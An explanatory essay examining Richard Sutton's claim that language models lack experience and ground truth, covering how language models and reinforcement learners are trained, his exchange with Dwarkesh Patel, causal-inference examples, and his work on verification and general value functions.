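# Does predicting human text count as learning from experience with ground truth?

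## Sutton's objection and the background needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Developers build these models by fitting a network of adjustable numbers to an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. The method has worked so well that much of the field sees it as the foundation for any more general machine intelligence. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, disagrees. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. He objects that a language model learns what people would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no way to detect when it is wrong.

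Sutton's objection rests on a comparison between two ways of learning, so readers need to understand both before they can judge whether the comparison is fair.

### How a language model is made

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the examples of "apple", which is one token, and "unbelievable", which is made of the three tokens "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. The model is a mathematical function that takes any finite string of tokens and returns, for every token on the list, the probability that it comes next. The adjustable numbers inside the function are called weights, and training the model means changing them.

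The first and longest phase is pretraining. The training program takes a passage from the data, feeds the opening tokens to the network, and collects the network's probabilities for the next one. It then compares these with the token that really stands next in the passage and computes a penalty, the log loss:

loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across all the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.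 Many developers now also train on pictures and audio, so the text-only model that people mostly argue about is partly a simplification.

Pretraining produces a base model, which reliably does only one thing, continue text. If given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with four more questions, as in an exam paper. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes the base model as "knowledge without behavior".

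Developers shape the model's behaviour in post-training. They usually begin with demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses, and train the model to predict the responses token by token, as in pretraining. They may then use human preferences. In the standard procedure, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model generates several responses to the same request, people rank them, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the second network, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

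A newer method replaces the human judge with an automatic check, whose result is usually called a verifiable reward. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a piece of code, a program tests the result, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers working on reasoning and agents often skip the preference stage and train directly on verifiable rewards. The guide also notes that this training can only reinforce attempts the model already makes. It would therefore have nothing to reinforce in a model that learned no useful habits from pretraining.

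The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. For this reason, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts "just next-token predictors" as a description of the mechanism but not as a full account of the systems built on it.

Finally the developer deploys the model, normally with its weights fixed. In use, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's output in pretraining was a forecast of the next token in someone else's text, but now the next token is the model's own output, so there is no existing text to compare it with. A user's reply is added to the input and can change the model's behaviour considerably, an effect called in-context learning,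 but the weights stay the same until the developer next trains them.

A deployed system also contains more than the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, filters and access to the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the code that wraps a model, calls external tools, and loops through reasoning, acting and observing until a task is done. A system with a harness can run a program or send a message and then take in the result.

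The phrase "language model" may refer to a base model, a model further trained with reinforcement learning, or a whole deployed system. Much of the disagreement over Sutton's view comes from switching between these meanings without saying so.

### How a reinforcement learner works

A base model learns by supervised learning in a broad sense, because its training data contain the output it should have given for each input. A reinforcement learner has no such examples. It takes an action in a situation, then receives a new situation and a number called the reward. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, describes reward as a signal about the quality of the learner's behaviour. The reward does not identify the best action, so the learner has to find it by trying different actions.

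Its task is to increase reward over the long run, which researchers usually write as the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Sutton describes such a learner as having four parts. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. The value function estimates G, which is how well things will go from here. The perception component identifies the learner's current situation. The transition model predicts what will follow each possible action.

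The value function deals with the awkward fact that rewards often come late. In chess the only reward that matters arrives at the end of the game. Sutton's best-known invention, temporal-difference learning, gets round the wait by comparing one prediction with the next:

δ = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

V is the value function's estimate and r is the reward just received. If a player captures a rook and the estimated chance of winning goes up, δ is positive even though nobody has won yet. The learner uses δ both to correct the old estimate and to make the capturing move more likely in future.

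The transition model learns from a richer source, because every sensation that follows an action is evidence about what that action does, whether or not a reward comes with it. The transition model is what Sutton means by a model of the world, and it covers much more than physics. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (Hu, 2026) reports that in a talk in Shanghai in July 2026, he gave the example of whether one would be happy after accepting a certain job. He also declines to call a bare neural network a "model", which affects how to interpret his claim that language models don't have a model of the world.

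The log loss and δ both measure the gap between a prediction and what arrives next. But what arrives next for the reinforcement learner depends on its actions, whereas the next token of a training passage is the same whatever the network predicts.

### The exchange with Dwarkesh Patel

Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor, for work on reinforcement learning that goes back to the early 1980s. His opinions on language models were already known, but they reached a much larger audience in September 2025 through a long conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The transcript, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, is still the fullest short source for the objection, partly because Patel repeatedly disagreed with him.

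Patel suggested that a system able to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text must have built a model of the world. Sutton disagreed almost entirely. He said that language models imitate beings who have a model of the world, which is not the same as having one. In his view, they predict what people would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

Patel then made the more modest suggestion that imitation might give a model a good prior, a stock of reasonable first guesses, from which it can learn by experience. Sutton answered that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so there can be no prior where nothing counts as the truth. A reinforcement learner has a definition of the right action, the one that brings reward, and can test advice against it. Sutton argued that a language model in a conversation has no such definition, and that the feedback it gets does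 not show what the right thing to say would have been.

Sutton said that a language model does not really predict how its conversation partner will respond. Patel pointed out that one can ask it for a prediction. Sutton granted that the model would answer well, but said this was not a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model will not change if something else happens. Patel asked whether next-token prediction was not exactly that, a prediction followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's action, what it should say, and "not what the world will give them in response to what they do."

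Patel's description fits pretraining, where the weights change after every bad prediction, while Sutton's fits deployment, where the token is an action and the weights stay fixed. Neither man distinguished the two phases at that point, and the conversation moved on to goals.

Sutton accepts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the model's goal, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." Patel then asked about models further trained with reinforcement learning, which had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He did not think the success would carry over to the physical world, because a system can compute the consequences of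 mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of physical actions by trying them.

### The objection as six premises

Sutton did not lay out his case as a formal argument. Drawn together from the interview, it has roughly these steps.

1. Experience is what happens to a learner that acts. It is a stream of sensations, actions and rewards that goes on for as long as the learner exists, and Sutton quotes Alan Turing's wish for a machine that can learn from it.
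2. Knowledge is prediction that the learner can check. What a learner knows is about its own stream: what will follow if it acts in a certain way, or which events follow which. Because the knowledge concerns the stream, the stream can test it.
3. Text shows only what people say. A training passage presents a situation and what some person did in it, with the implicit suggestion to do likewise.
4. So a model that learns from text acquires no world model, in the strict sense of a model that predicts what follows from each action.
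5. Such a model has no goal, and without a goal nothing it says is right or wrong.
6. Surprise does not change a deployed model. When events go against what it said, its weights remain the same.

Some of these premises could be false while others are true. Premise 4 is meant to follow from the ones before it, so finding a world model inside a network trained on text would be a reason to check which of those is false. Premise 5 is mainly about base models, as Sutton's concession about mathematics shows. Premise 6 is only about deployment. It could be true of a system that had learned an excellent world model from text, and companies could make it false by changing how they run their systems, without affecting the other premises.

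Sutton supports the argument by disputing a common defence of language models, that children also begin by imitating. He told Patel that infants wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone supplying examples of the muscle movements they ought to make. He recognises basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. He regards school as a late human peculiarity on which nobody should base a theory of learning, and points out that "squirrels don't go to school." Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that skills such as Arctic seal hunting are too complicated for anyone to reason out alone and survive only because the young copy their elders. Sutton accepted the account but called what it describes a small thing on top of trial and error. If he is right about animals, learning from human text seems an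 odd place to start. The six premises do not depend on this claim, though, since a machine might learn well in a way that animals do not.

### The replies, and a quarrel over words

The first main reply is that pretraining does have a ground truth, because each next token in the training data is a real outcome that the model did not choose, and training checks the model's prediction against it. Patel (2025) returned to the dispute in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, about a week after the conversation. The second reply is that text about the world reflects so much of the world's structure that a network can predict it well only by building a model of that structure, and that researchers can find such models inside networks.

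The dispute bears on Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argued from the history of chess, Go, speech and vision programs that general methods which exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many people read the essay as a justification for training ever larger language models. Sutton, however, suspects that training on internet text is another way of building in human knowledge, and that systems that learn from experience will overtake this approach.

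He has not softened his position since. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that, in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he presented language models as an example of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation, and also as a counterexample, because they depend on what people have written. He left open which would win out. In June, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and so cannot make real discoveries. In July he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which is to build agents that learn while they run. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes his announcement that intelligence "is created and maintained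 from run-time experience". In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said of deployed language models, "Their weights never change."

Some commentators think the original conversation was a disagreement about words rather than facts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a detailed commentary on it, found it reasonable to suppose that a system that learns continually from the real world might work better than present ones, but he rejected Sutton's vocabulary. He thought Sutton used words such as "intelligent" and "goal" in ways that matched neither their definitions nor ordinary usage, and that led to absurd conclusions, such as that language models are not intelligent at all. One of his commenters said that Patel's standard of intelligence was science, mathematics and engineering while Sutton's was infants, and that this came out far too late in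 the conversation to help. Another said that under McCarthy's definition the goals need not be the agent's own, since a servant can be intelligent in pursuing what somebody else wants.

The complaint applies most strongly to premise 5. If a goal must by definition be a goal of changing the world, then predicting tokens is not one, and no experiment could show otherwise. Premise 1 has a similar problem, since Sutton defines what counts as experience before anyone has looked at a model. But experiments can address whether a network trained on text can predict the effects of actions, and what changes in a deployed system when its predictions fail.

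## What counts as experience

Sutton uses "experience" in a narrow sense. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) describe an agent that has access to its environment only through its observations, actions and rewards. They contrast this "ordinary experience" with special training sets, human assistance and access to the world's internal structure. They also want the learning algorithm to work under the same conditions at every moment, with no separate period in which it gets better information.

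Pretraining happens in a separate period and uses a special training set, so by this definition it can't be experience. Sutton told Patel that a language model learns from something that "will never be available during its normal life." Once a chatbot is in use, no text shows it what it should have written next.

In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton counts both reinforcement learning and predictive learning as involving experience, but excludes supervised learning because it relies on special training data. Pretraining has the form of predictive learning, since the network guesses what comes next and then receives it, but developers collected its data beforehand, as in supervised learning. Sutton's complaint about pretraining must therefore be about where the data come from, because he accepts guessing and correcting in predictive learning.

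### Turing's remark of 1947

The line from Alan Turing that Sutton likes to quote comes from a lecture Turing gave in London in 1947. The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. Jack Copeland, editor of *The Essential Turing*, calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

Turing was answering the complaint that computers only do what their instructions tell them. He imagined a machine that could alter its own instructions until it worked in ways nobody had foreseen, like a pupil who had learnt much from his master and then added more by his own work. He thought it would probably be easy to write fixed instructions that let a machine beat an average chess player, but he didn't consider such a victory significant. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said. He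 added that letting a machine alter its own instructions provided the mechanism for this but did not get anyone very far.

In the lecture, Turing contrasted learning with fixed instructions, and the contrast has nothing to do with text. He went on to compare a mathematician's long training with putting instructions into a machine. He also said that the machine must have contact with human beings so that it can adapt to their standards, and suggested chess because the opponent's moves would provide that contact. This is interaction, which fits Sutton's view. But the remark better supports his complaint about machines that stop learning than his complaint about machines that learn from people.

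### The "era of experience"

In 2025 Sutton gave a fuller account in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, written with David Silver, a former student known for the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They argue that human data are running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that such data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then produced a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs.

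They expect the agents of the new era to differ from chatbots in four ways. One is that an agent's experience will form a single long stream. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could track sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice, whereas little or nothing carries over from one chatbot conversation to the next.

Agents will also act and observe in ways other than conversation. They will run code, use a computer through the same screen a person uses, point a telescope, or move a robotic arm in a laboratory.

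Silver and Sutton say that agents' rewards will come from the results of their actions. They object to "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its results. For example, an expert who approves of a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while a user who bakes the cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward.

Finally, agents will plan with a model of what their actions do to the world, instead of reasoning only as people do. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. An agent trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses and running experiments, and an agent that only imitates the reasoning of its own period cannot do the same.

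The cake example shows that what counts as experience doesn't depend on whether the feedback comes from a person, since both the expert and the user are people giving opinions. According to a footnote, a dog learns entirely from experience, and human behaviour is part of that experience. Another footnote allows an agent to adapt by any means, including in-context learning. This is more favourable to current systems than Sutton's comments in interviews, where he complains that their weights are fixed.

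### Three things the word can mean

People who argue about whether language models have experience may be asking whether the data arrive in sequence, whether the data are about the world, or whether the learner's own actions caused the data. Some imaginary learners help distinguish these questions.

Pretraining on text is much like learning from a century of ships' logs without ever having been to sea. A clerk learning this way covers each entry, guesses it from the ones before, and then looks. His data arrive in sequence and are about the world, because the entries are records of winds, positions and wrecks. But they contain only what some officer thought worth writing down, and nothing the clerk does affects a ship.

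A program that learns to drive from video and steering records of another driver has more direct evidence about the road than one that learns from text, because no writer has chosen what to mention. The records may even include all three of Sutton's series, if someone also logged a reward. But the other driver chose the actions, so the records don't show what would have happened if the program had braked where the driver did not.

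A person who had never been able to move and who watched a street from a window would still get first-hand data throughout her life. She could predict what would happen and be surprised. Sutton's slides count predictive learning as involving experience, and he told Patel that knowledge can be about which events follow other events. By that standard she would have a great deal of experience, though she would lack one of the three series in *The Alberta Plan*'s definition.

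Like the clerk, a base model learns from data that don't depend on its own actions. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards changes this, because the result of each test depends on what the model wrote, even if the environment is tiny. A deployed system that runs code and reads the error message also sees the consequences of its actions, whether or not it learns anything lasting from them.

Data that a learner produces counts as experience only if something outside the learner responds to what it does. A model that trains on its own essays gets no such response, even though it produced the data. Developers often train models on synthetic data, meaning text or simulated situations that a program has generated. In the interview published by Sequoia Capital, Khurram Javed denied that this is experience, because a human expert has to decide which synthetic data are good. He did not object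 to a simulator that the agent builds itself and corrects when events differ from the simulation.

### Why acting makes a difference

Suppose a hospital has treated 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors gave a new drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Given the drug | Recovered | Not given the drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
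| 100 mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

The drug adds ten percentage points to the chance of recovery in both groups. The treated patients did worse overall because most of them were severely ill to begin with, so someone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that the drug does harm.

The bottom row correctly answers one question: if a patient in these records got the drug, how likely is it that the patient recovered? A doctor deciding on treatment needs the answer to another: if I give the drug, how likely is recovery? Statisticians mark the difference by writing do(drug) for an action that someone imposes from outside, called an intervention. The two calculations are

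P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70

The upper line weights the two recovery rates by the shares of severe and mild cases among patients who got the drug. The lower line uses the shares among all patients, because giving someone the drug does not make their illness more severe. The same sum for patients without the drug gives 0.60, so the ten-point benefit reappears.

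If the records leave out severity, adding more records will not help. Data from a million patients would only give more precise estimates of the misleading figures, 58% and 72%. A doctor who tossed a coin to decide whether each patient got the drug would find about 70% and 60% without measuring severity, because treatment would no longer depend on how ill patients were. The clerk's logbooks can mislead him in the same way as the patient records. He may notice that ships that shortened sail lost more men, when the reason is that captains shorten sail in storms.

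This is the best argument for Sutton's insistence on action, but it doesn't support everything he concludes from it. A doctor who keeps treating mainly severe cases is acting and watching the results, but she will still see 58% and 72%. A learner can find the drug's true effect if the choice of treatment doesn't depend on a hidden cause of the outcome, or if the learner knows what the choice depended on. A reader can therefore learn the effect without treating anyone, if the records list severity or if somebody has published the result of a coin-toss trial.

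### Models that take their own actions for evidence

A model trained to predict an expert's behaviour can make the hospital's mistake about itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model is trained on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

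When the model then has to play, it picks a box at random, as its predictions suggest, and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is one half. It makes this error, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was. The calculation used for the drug avoids the error, with the location of the prize in place of the severity of the illness.

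Another version of the demonstration uses a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%, and the expert picks the best arm 60% of the time. The model does not know which arm is best and has twenty turns to imitate the expert. When it treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it pulled the same bad arm nineteen times and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

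Six short runs can't tell us how often real language models make this error. But the model in the demonstration had exactly the right probabilities, so better prediction would not have prevented the error. Ortega and colleagues add that the error is small when the observations already reveal the hidden fact, as a long and detailed conversation might.

Ortega and colleagues apply the argument directly to language models, treating the tokens a model generates as actions and the user's tokens as observations. A doctor who writes "the scan shows a fracture" has normally looked at the scan. A model that generates the same sentence and then reads it back as input has learned nothing about the patient, but a pure predictor will continue as though somebody had looked at the scan. Ortega and colleagues also warn against adding a model's output to its own training data, which would only confirm its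 delusions. In their words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

Their remedy is to let the model act during training and ask the expert what he would have done at that point. The training penalty depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's choice. The expert must be available throughout training. They found no general solution for a learner that has only recordings, unless it makes assumptions about what the expert might have known.

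### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Two years later, another group at DeepMind reported a more hopeful result. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to run new experiments successfully by reading about past ones.

The experiment used small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, some of which raised or lowered others. These links changed from one episode to the next. The agent first had five moves, enough to set each variable once and watch what happened to the rest. Then it had to make one named variable as large as possible. A programmed expert did this perfectly, and the agent learned only by predicting the expert's recorded actions.

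D had no direct or indirect influence on E in any training episode. In the tests, D lay on the strongest route to E, and the agent had to act for itself. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices were closer to the best policy than to any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations alone. In a harder version with ten variables, a signal marked five of them as relevant. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even for sets of variables it had never seen together in training.

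Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text, on a game described in words. The player sees three objects and gets a reward for choosing the one that differs from the others in the feature that counts, which may be colour, shape or texture. The player can find out which feature counts by changing a feature of one object, choosing an object and seeing whether a reward follows. The model read four example games in which one of two features always counted, then had to play a game in which the third did. It succeeded only when the examples included written explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples for how well they worked on the two familiar features, so the result shows only what the model could do with good help.

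The two papers are compatible. The expert with the boxes had private knowledge that was missing from the recordings. The expert in the five-variable worlds had to discover the links by experiment, and the recordings included the results that determined its final choice. Ortega and colleagues accept that a predictor can safely act on its predictions when there is no such hidden factor. Human writing includes both kinds of record. A laboratory report gives the reason for each step and its result, while the message "sell today" may give neither. Lampinen and colleagues point out that data from an experiment remain experimental data, rather than mere observations, for someone who reads the paper instead of writing it.

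Their result is consistent with part of Sutton's claim. In the tests, the agent could not discover how D affected E by watching. It had to intervene, and a follow-up experiment confirmed that it did. But it had learned from the recordings, without acting, how to look for the effect. This is roughly what Patel meant when he suggested that imitation could provide a starting point for experience. The worlds were very simple, though, and Lampinen and colleagues expect agents with active training to develop more robust strategies.

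### Is the next token an action?

Sutton told Patel that the next token is what a language model "should say". This description fits some stages of the model's lifecycle better than others.

Suppose the pretraining data include a transcript of a medical appointment. The log loss applies to every token, whoever is speaking, so the network has to predict the doctor's question from the greeting and then the patient's answer from the question. The answer is a result of the doctor's question, so the network is predicting a response to somebody's action. The training target is what the speakers said, not what they should have said. If the patient lies or swears, the more probability the network gave to those words, the lower its loss.

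Sutton's description fits the demonstrations used in post-training much better. When developers fine-tune a model for chat, they often compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens and use the user's tokens as input. The assistant's replies are examples of what the model should say.

When the model is in use, each token it produces is an action. Ordinarily, nothing compares the user's reply with what the model would have predicted.

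Sutton's further claim that language models don't predict what the user will say back is therefore wrong about base models. Pretraining scores their predictions of people's replies wherever the data contain dialogue, and a base model will continue a conversation with the user's next turn as readily as with the assistant's. Chat fine-tuning that trains only on the assistant's tokens does not exercise this ability, but it starts from weights that already have it. The claim is right about an ordinary conversation with a deployed chatbot, where no prediction of the user's reply is checked and the weights don't change.

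This matters for Sutton's distinction between what people would say and what will happen, because for a chatbot, what happens next is the user's reply. Sutton has accepted this himself, since the world model that he and Silver want for their health assistant would predict future dialogue with the user as well as the user's heart rate and sleep.

A base model's predictions of replies to its own words may still be biased in the way Ortega and colleagues describe. Good salespeople ask for the order when the customer looks ready to buy, but a transcript doesn't record how the customer looked. A model trained on many such transcripts will predict that customers say yes when asked, and may generate the question far too early. Correcting that prediction would require data from conversations in which the model's own output determined when the question came.

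## Knowledge as predictions that the learner can check

Sutton wanted machines to check their own knowledge long before large language models existed. He was then arguing against programs that relied on people to enter facts and correct mistakes. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) states what he called the verification principle, that a system can acquire and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself."

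Sutton (2001) gave a practical reason for this in a note written three days earlier. He wrote that a system with a great deal of knowledge will inevitably have some of it wrong, and that either people or the machine must find the errors. If people have to find them, the system cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads.

### From chess programs to chairs

Early chess programs often contained rules, written by programmers, for what kind of move to make in each kind of position. As the rules multiplied, they interfered with one another and needed constant repair. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, instead searched through possible continuations, so it could check for itself whether a move led to a good position. Sutton counted this as verification, but only of the moves. Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it scored the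 positions it reached with a function that people had tuned and that it never tested. Sutton thought the backgammon program TD-Gammon did better because it assessed and improved its own scoring function.

Sutton's example of the opposite approach was CYC, an enormous hand-built database of common-sense facts. Such a database may contain the sentence "Birds have wings", but it can't check whether they do. In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021), which he began with Sutton and had largely finished by 2013, Mark Ring recalls that the CYC project once asked visitors to its website to confirm statements such as "Most canes are heavier than most bed pillows." He concluded that CYC lacked experience of the real world. Present language models answer such questions easily without having lifted a cane or a pillow. Ring was therefore wrong if he meant that only experience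 could supply the answer, though these models still can't check it by lifting the objects if they have learned about them only from text.

Sutton (2001) also distinguished grounded knowledge from verifiable knowledge. A robot's knowledge is grounded if it is connected to what the robot senses and does. It is verifiable if the robot can also tell when that knowledge is wrong. A robot with a visual chair detector has grounded knowledge of chairs, but people still have to tell it which objects are chairs. If the robot can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct the detector without help. Sutton complained that most robots of the time had only grounded knowledge. For example, a robot might classify something as a doorway, fail to get through it, and go on classifying similar things as doorways.

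He admitted that verification takes a lot of work. It is easy to write down "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor", but to verify it, a robot must find the stairs, open doors, deal with a closed stairway and recognise that it has arrived.

Pretraining addresses one of the concerns Sutton raised in 2001, because nobody has to label the data. But if a base model predicts "wings" after "birds have", the next token in the text shows only what somebody wrote, not whether birds have wings. Sutton's chair test differs because the chair itself determines the result.

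### General value functions

To make the principle precise, Sutton needed a general form for knowledge that a machine could test. A year earlier, Sutton (2000) had proposed that much, perhaps most, of what we know consists of predictions that depend on the current situation, a way of behaving, and an event that ends the period they cover. For example, knowing how long it takes to drive to work is a prediction that starts from home, assumes that one drives the usual way, and ends on arrival. One can check it by driving to work and looking at the clock.

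The mathematical version is the general value function. It extends the ordinary value function from reward to any signal, and whoever defines one has to choose

- a policy π, the way of behaving that the prediction assumes;
- a cumulant C, the signal to add up;
- a continuation factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the later part of the sum counts.

The value in situation s is then

v(s) = E[C₁ + γ₁C₂ + γ₁γ₂C₃ + …]

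where C₁ and γ₁ belong to the next step, C₂ and γ₂ to the one after, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen if the learner started in s and followed π. The continuation factor can change from step to step. Martha White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets it depend on the particular move from one situation to the next, and a factor of 0 ends the sum. To predict how many more moves a game will last, for instance, one sets the cumulant to 1 on every move and the continuation factor to 1 until the game ends, when it becomes 0.

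Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) argue in *Horde* that this gives a machine's knowledge "a clear notion of truth grounded in sensorimotor interaction". The formula defines the right answer, and the machine's estimate is accurate to the extent that it is close to that answer. They concede that one can rarely measure exactly how close it is. The right answer is an average over possible futures, and the machine observes only one of them.

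The machine learns its estimates by temporal-difference learning, with the cumulant in place of the reward:

δ = C + γv(s′) − v(s)

new v(s) = v(s) + αδ

Here s′ is the next situation and α, the step size, controls how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose a robot predicts whether it will bump into something if it keeps driving forward. The cumulant is 1 at a bump and 0 otherwise. The continuation factor is 0.9 until the bump, which ends the sum. If a bump is certain on the next step, the value is 1. If it is certain one step after that, the value is 0.9, and if two steps after, 0.81.

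The robot's estimate is 0.5. It drives forward one step and feels no bump, but its estimate in the new position is 0.9. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31, and with a step size of 0.1 the old estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.531. The estimate in the new position might be wrong too. But real bumps correct the estimates made just before them, and over many approaches the corrections spread to positions further away.

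### What the Alberta group built

In 2002 Michael Littman, Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed that an agent could describe its current situation through predictions. Their predictive state representation is a list of probabilities that certain observations would follow if the agent took certain actions. A robot that cannot see behind itself could represent a wall at its back as a high probability of a bump if it reversed. Ring reports that nearly all the work on these representations dealt with predictions one step ahead. He considered this too narrow for everyday knowledge, such as whether a door will open if someone turns the handle.

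Horde extended the idea to longer predictions on a real wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and the state of its motors. Many small learners, which Sutton and colleagues called demons, each estimated one general value function. One learned to predict how long the robot would take to reach an obstacle. Another learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and it adjusted when the experimenters moved the robot from carpet to mid-air and then to a wooden floor.

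Eight other demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor reading while the robot spun about at random for 100,000 steps. This is off-policy learning, in which a learner learns about one way of behaving while behaving in another. In another test, the robot wandered at random for about eight and a half hours, after which a demon trained on the recording could usually turn the robot towards a lamp and drive straight to it. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that they had only suggested how a robot might use a large collection of such knowledge.

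*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) then increased the number of predictions. "Nexting" is a psychologist's word for the small predictions that people and animals continually make about what they will sense next. The robot followed the wall of a two-metre pen with a lamp on one side and predicted 540 signals, each over four time scales from a tenth of a second to eight seconds. Its predictions of one light sensor rose before it reached the lamp and fell before it had passed. Most of the learning took less than half an hour. By the end, the error in these predictions was almost as low as that of the best possible weights, which the researchers calculated afterwards from the whole recording. The predictions got worse when the motors overheated and the robot stopped beside the lamp, but they later recovered.

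All the nexting predictions were about the policy the robot was following. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, had the robot choose among five actions at random and predict what each of its 53 sensors would read if it kept to a single action. About every five seconds, the robot stopped choosing at random and carried out one action for five seconds so that the researchers could compare the predictions with the result. On average, the predictions ended up more accurate than always guessing the mean outcome.

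The researchers then tried a thousand predictions about a thousand randomly generated policies. They couldn't test these by following each policy, because accurately testing a single two-second prediction takes more than thirty seconds of behaviour. Instead they tracked an internal measure of how well successive predictions agreed with each other and with the incoming signals. On a smaller set of 265 predictions, this measure had changed in much the same way as the directly tested error, even after the researchers deliberately erased what the robot had learned.

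| Experiment | Predictions | Policies they were about | Computing time per 100 ms cycle | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexting | 2,160 | 1 | 55 ms | 3 h 20 min |
| Off-policy, with direct tests | 795 | 5 | 45 ms | 7.3 h |
| Off-policy, no direct tests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 85 ms (faster computer) | 7 h |

The last experiment meets only a looser version of the requirement that Sutton illustrated with the chair. The robot received real sensor readings on every step, but it never followed most of the policies long enough to see whether its predictions about them came true. If its thousand predictions count as verified, indirect checks must sometimes be enough.

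### The next token as a general value function

Next-token prediction fits the same formula. Let s be the text so far and w any token on the model's list. Set the cumulant to 1 if the next token is w and to 0 if it is not, set the continuation factor to 0, and let the policy be that of the human writers. Every term after the first disappears, which leaves

v(s) = E[C₁] = P(next token is w, given s)

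This is the number that a language model outputs for w. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens estimates 100,000 of these general value functions at every position in the text.

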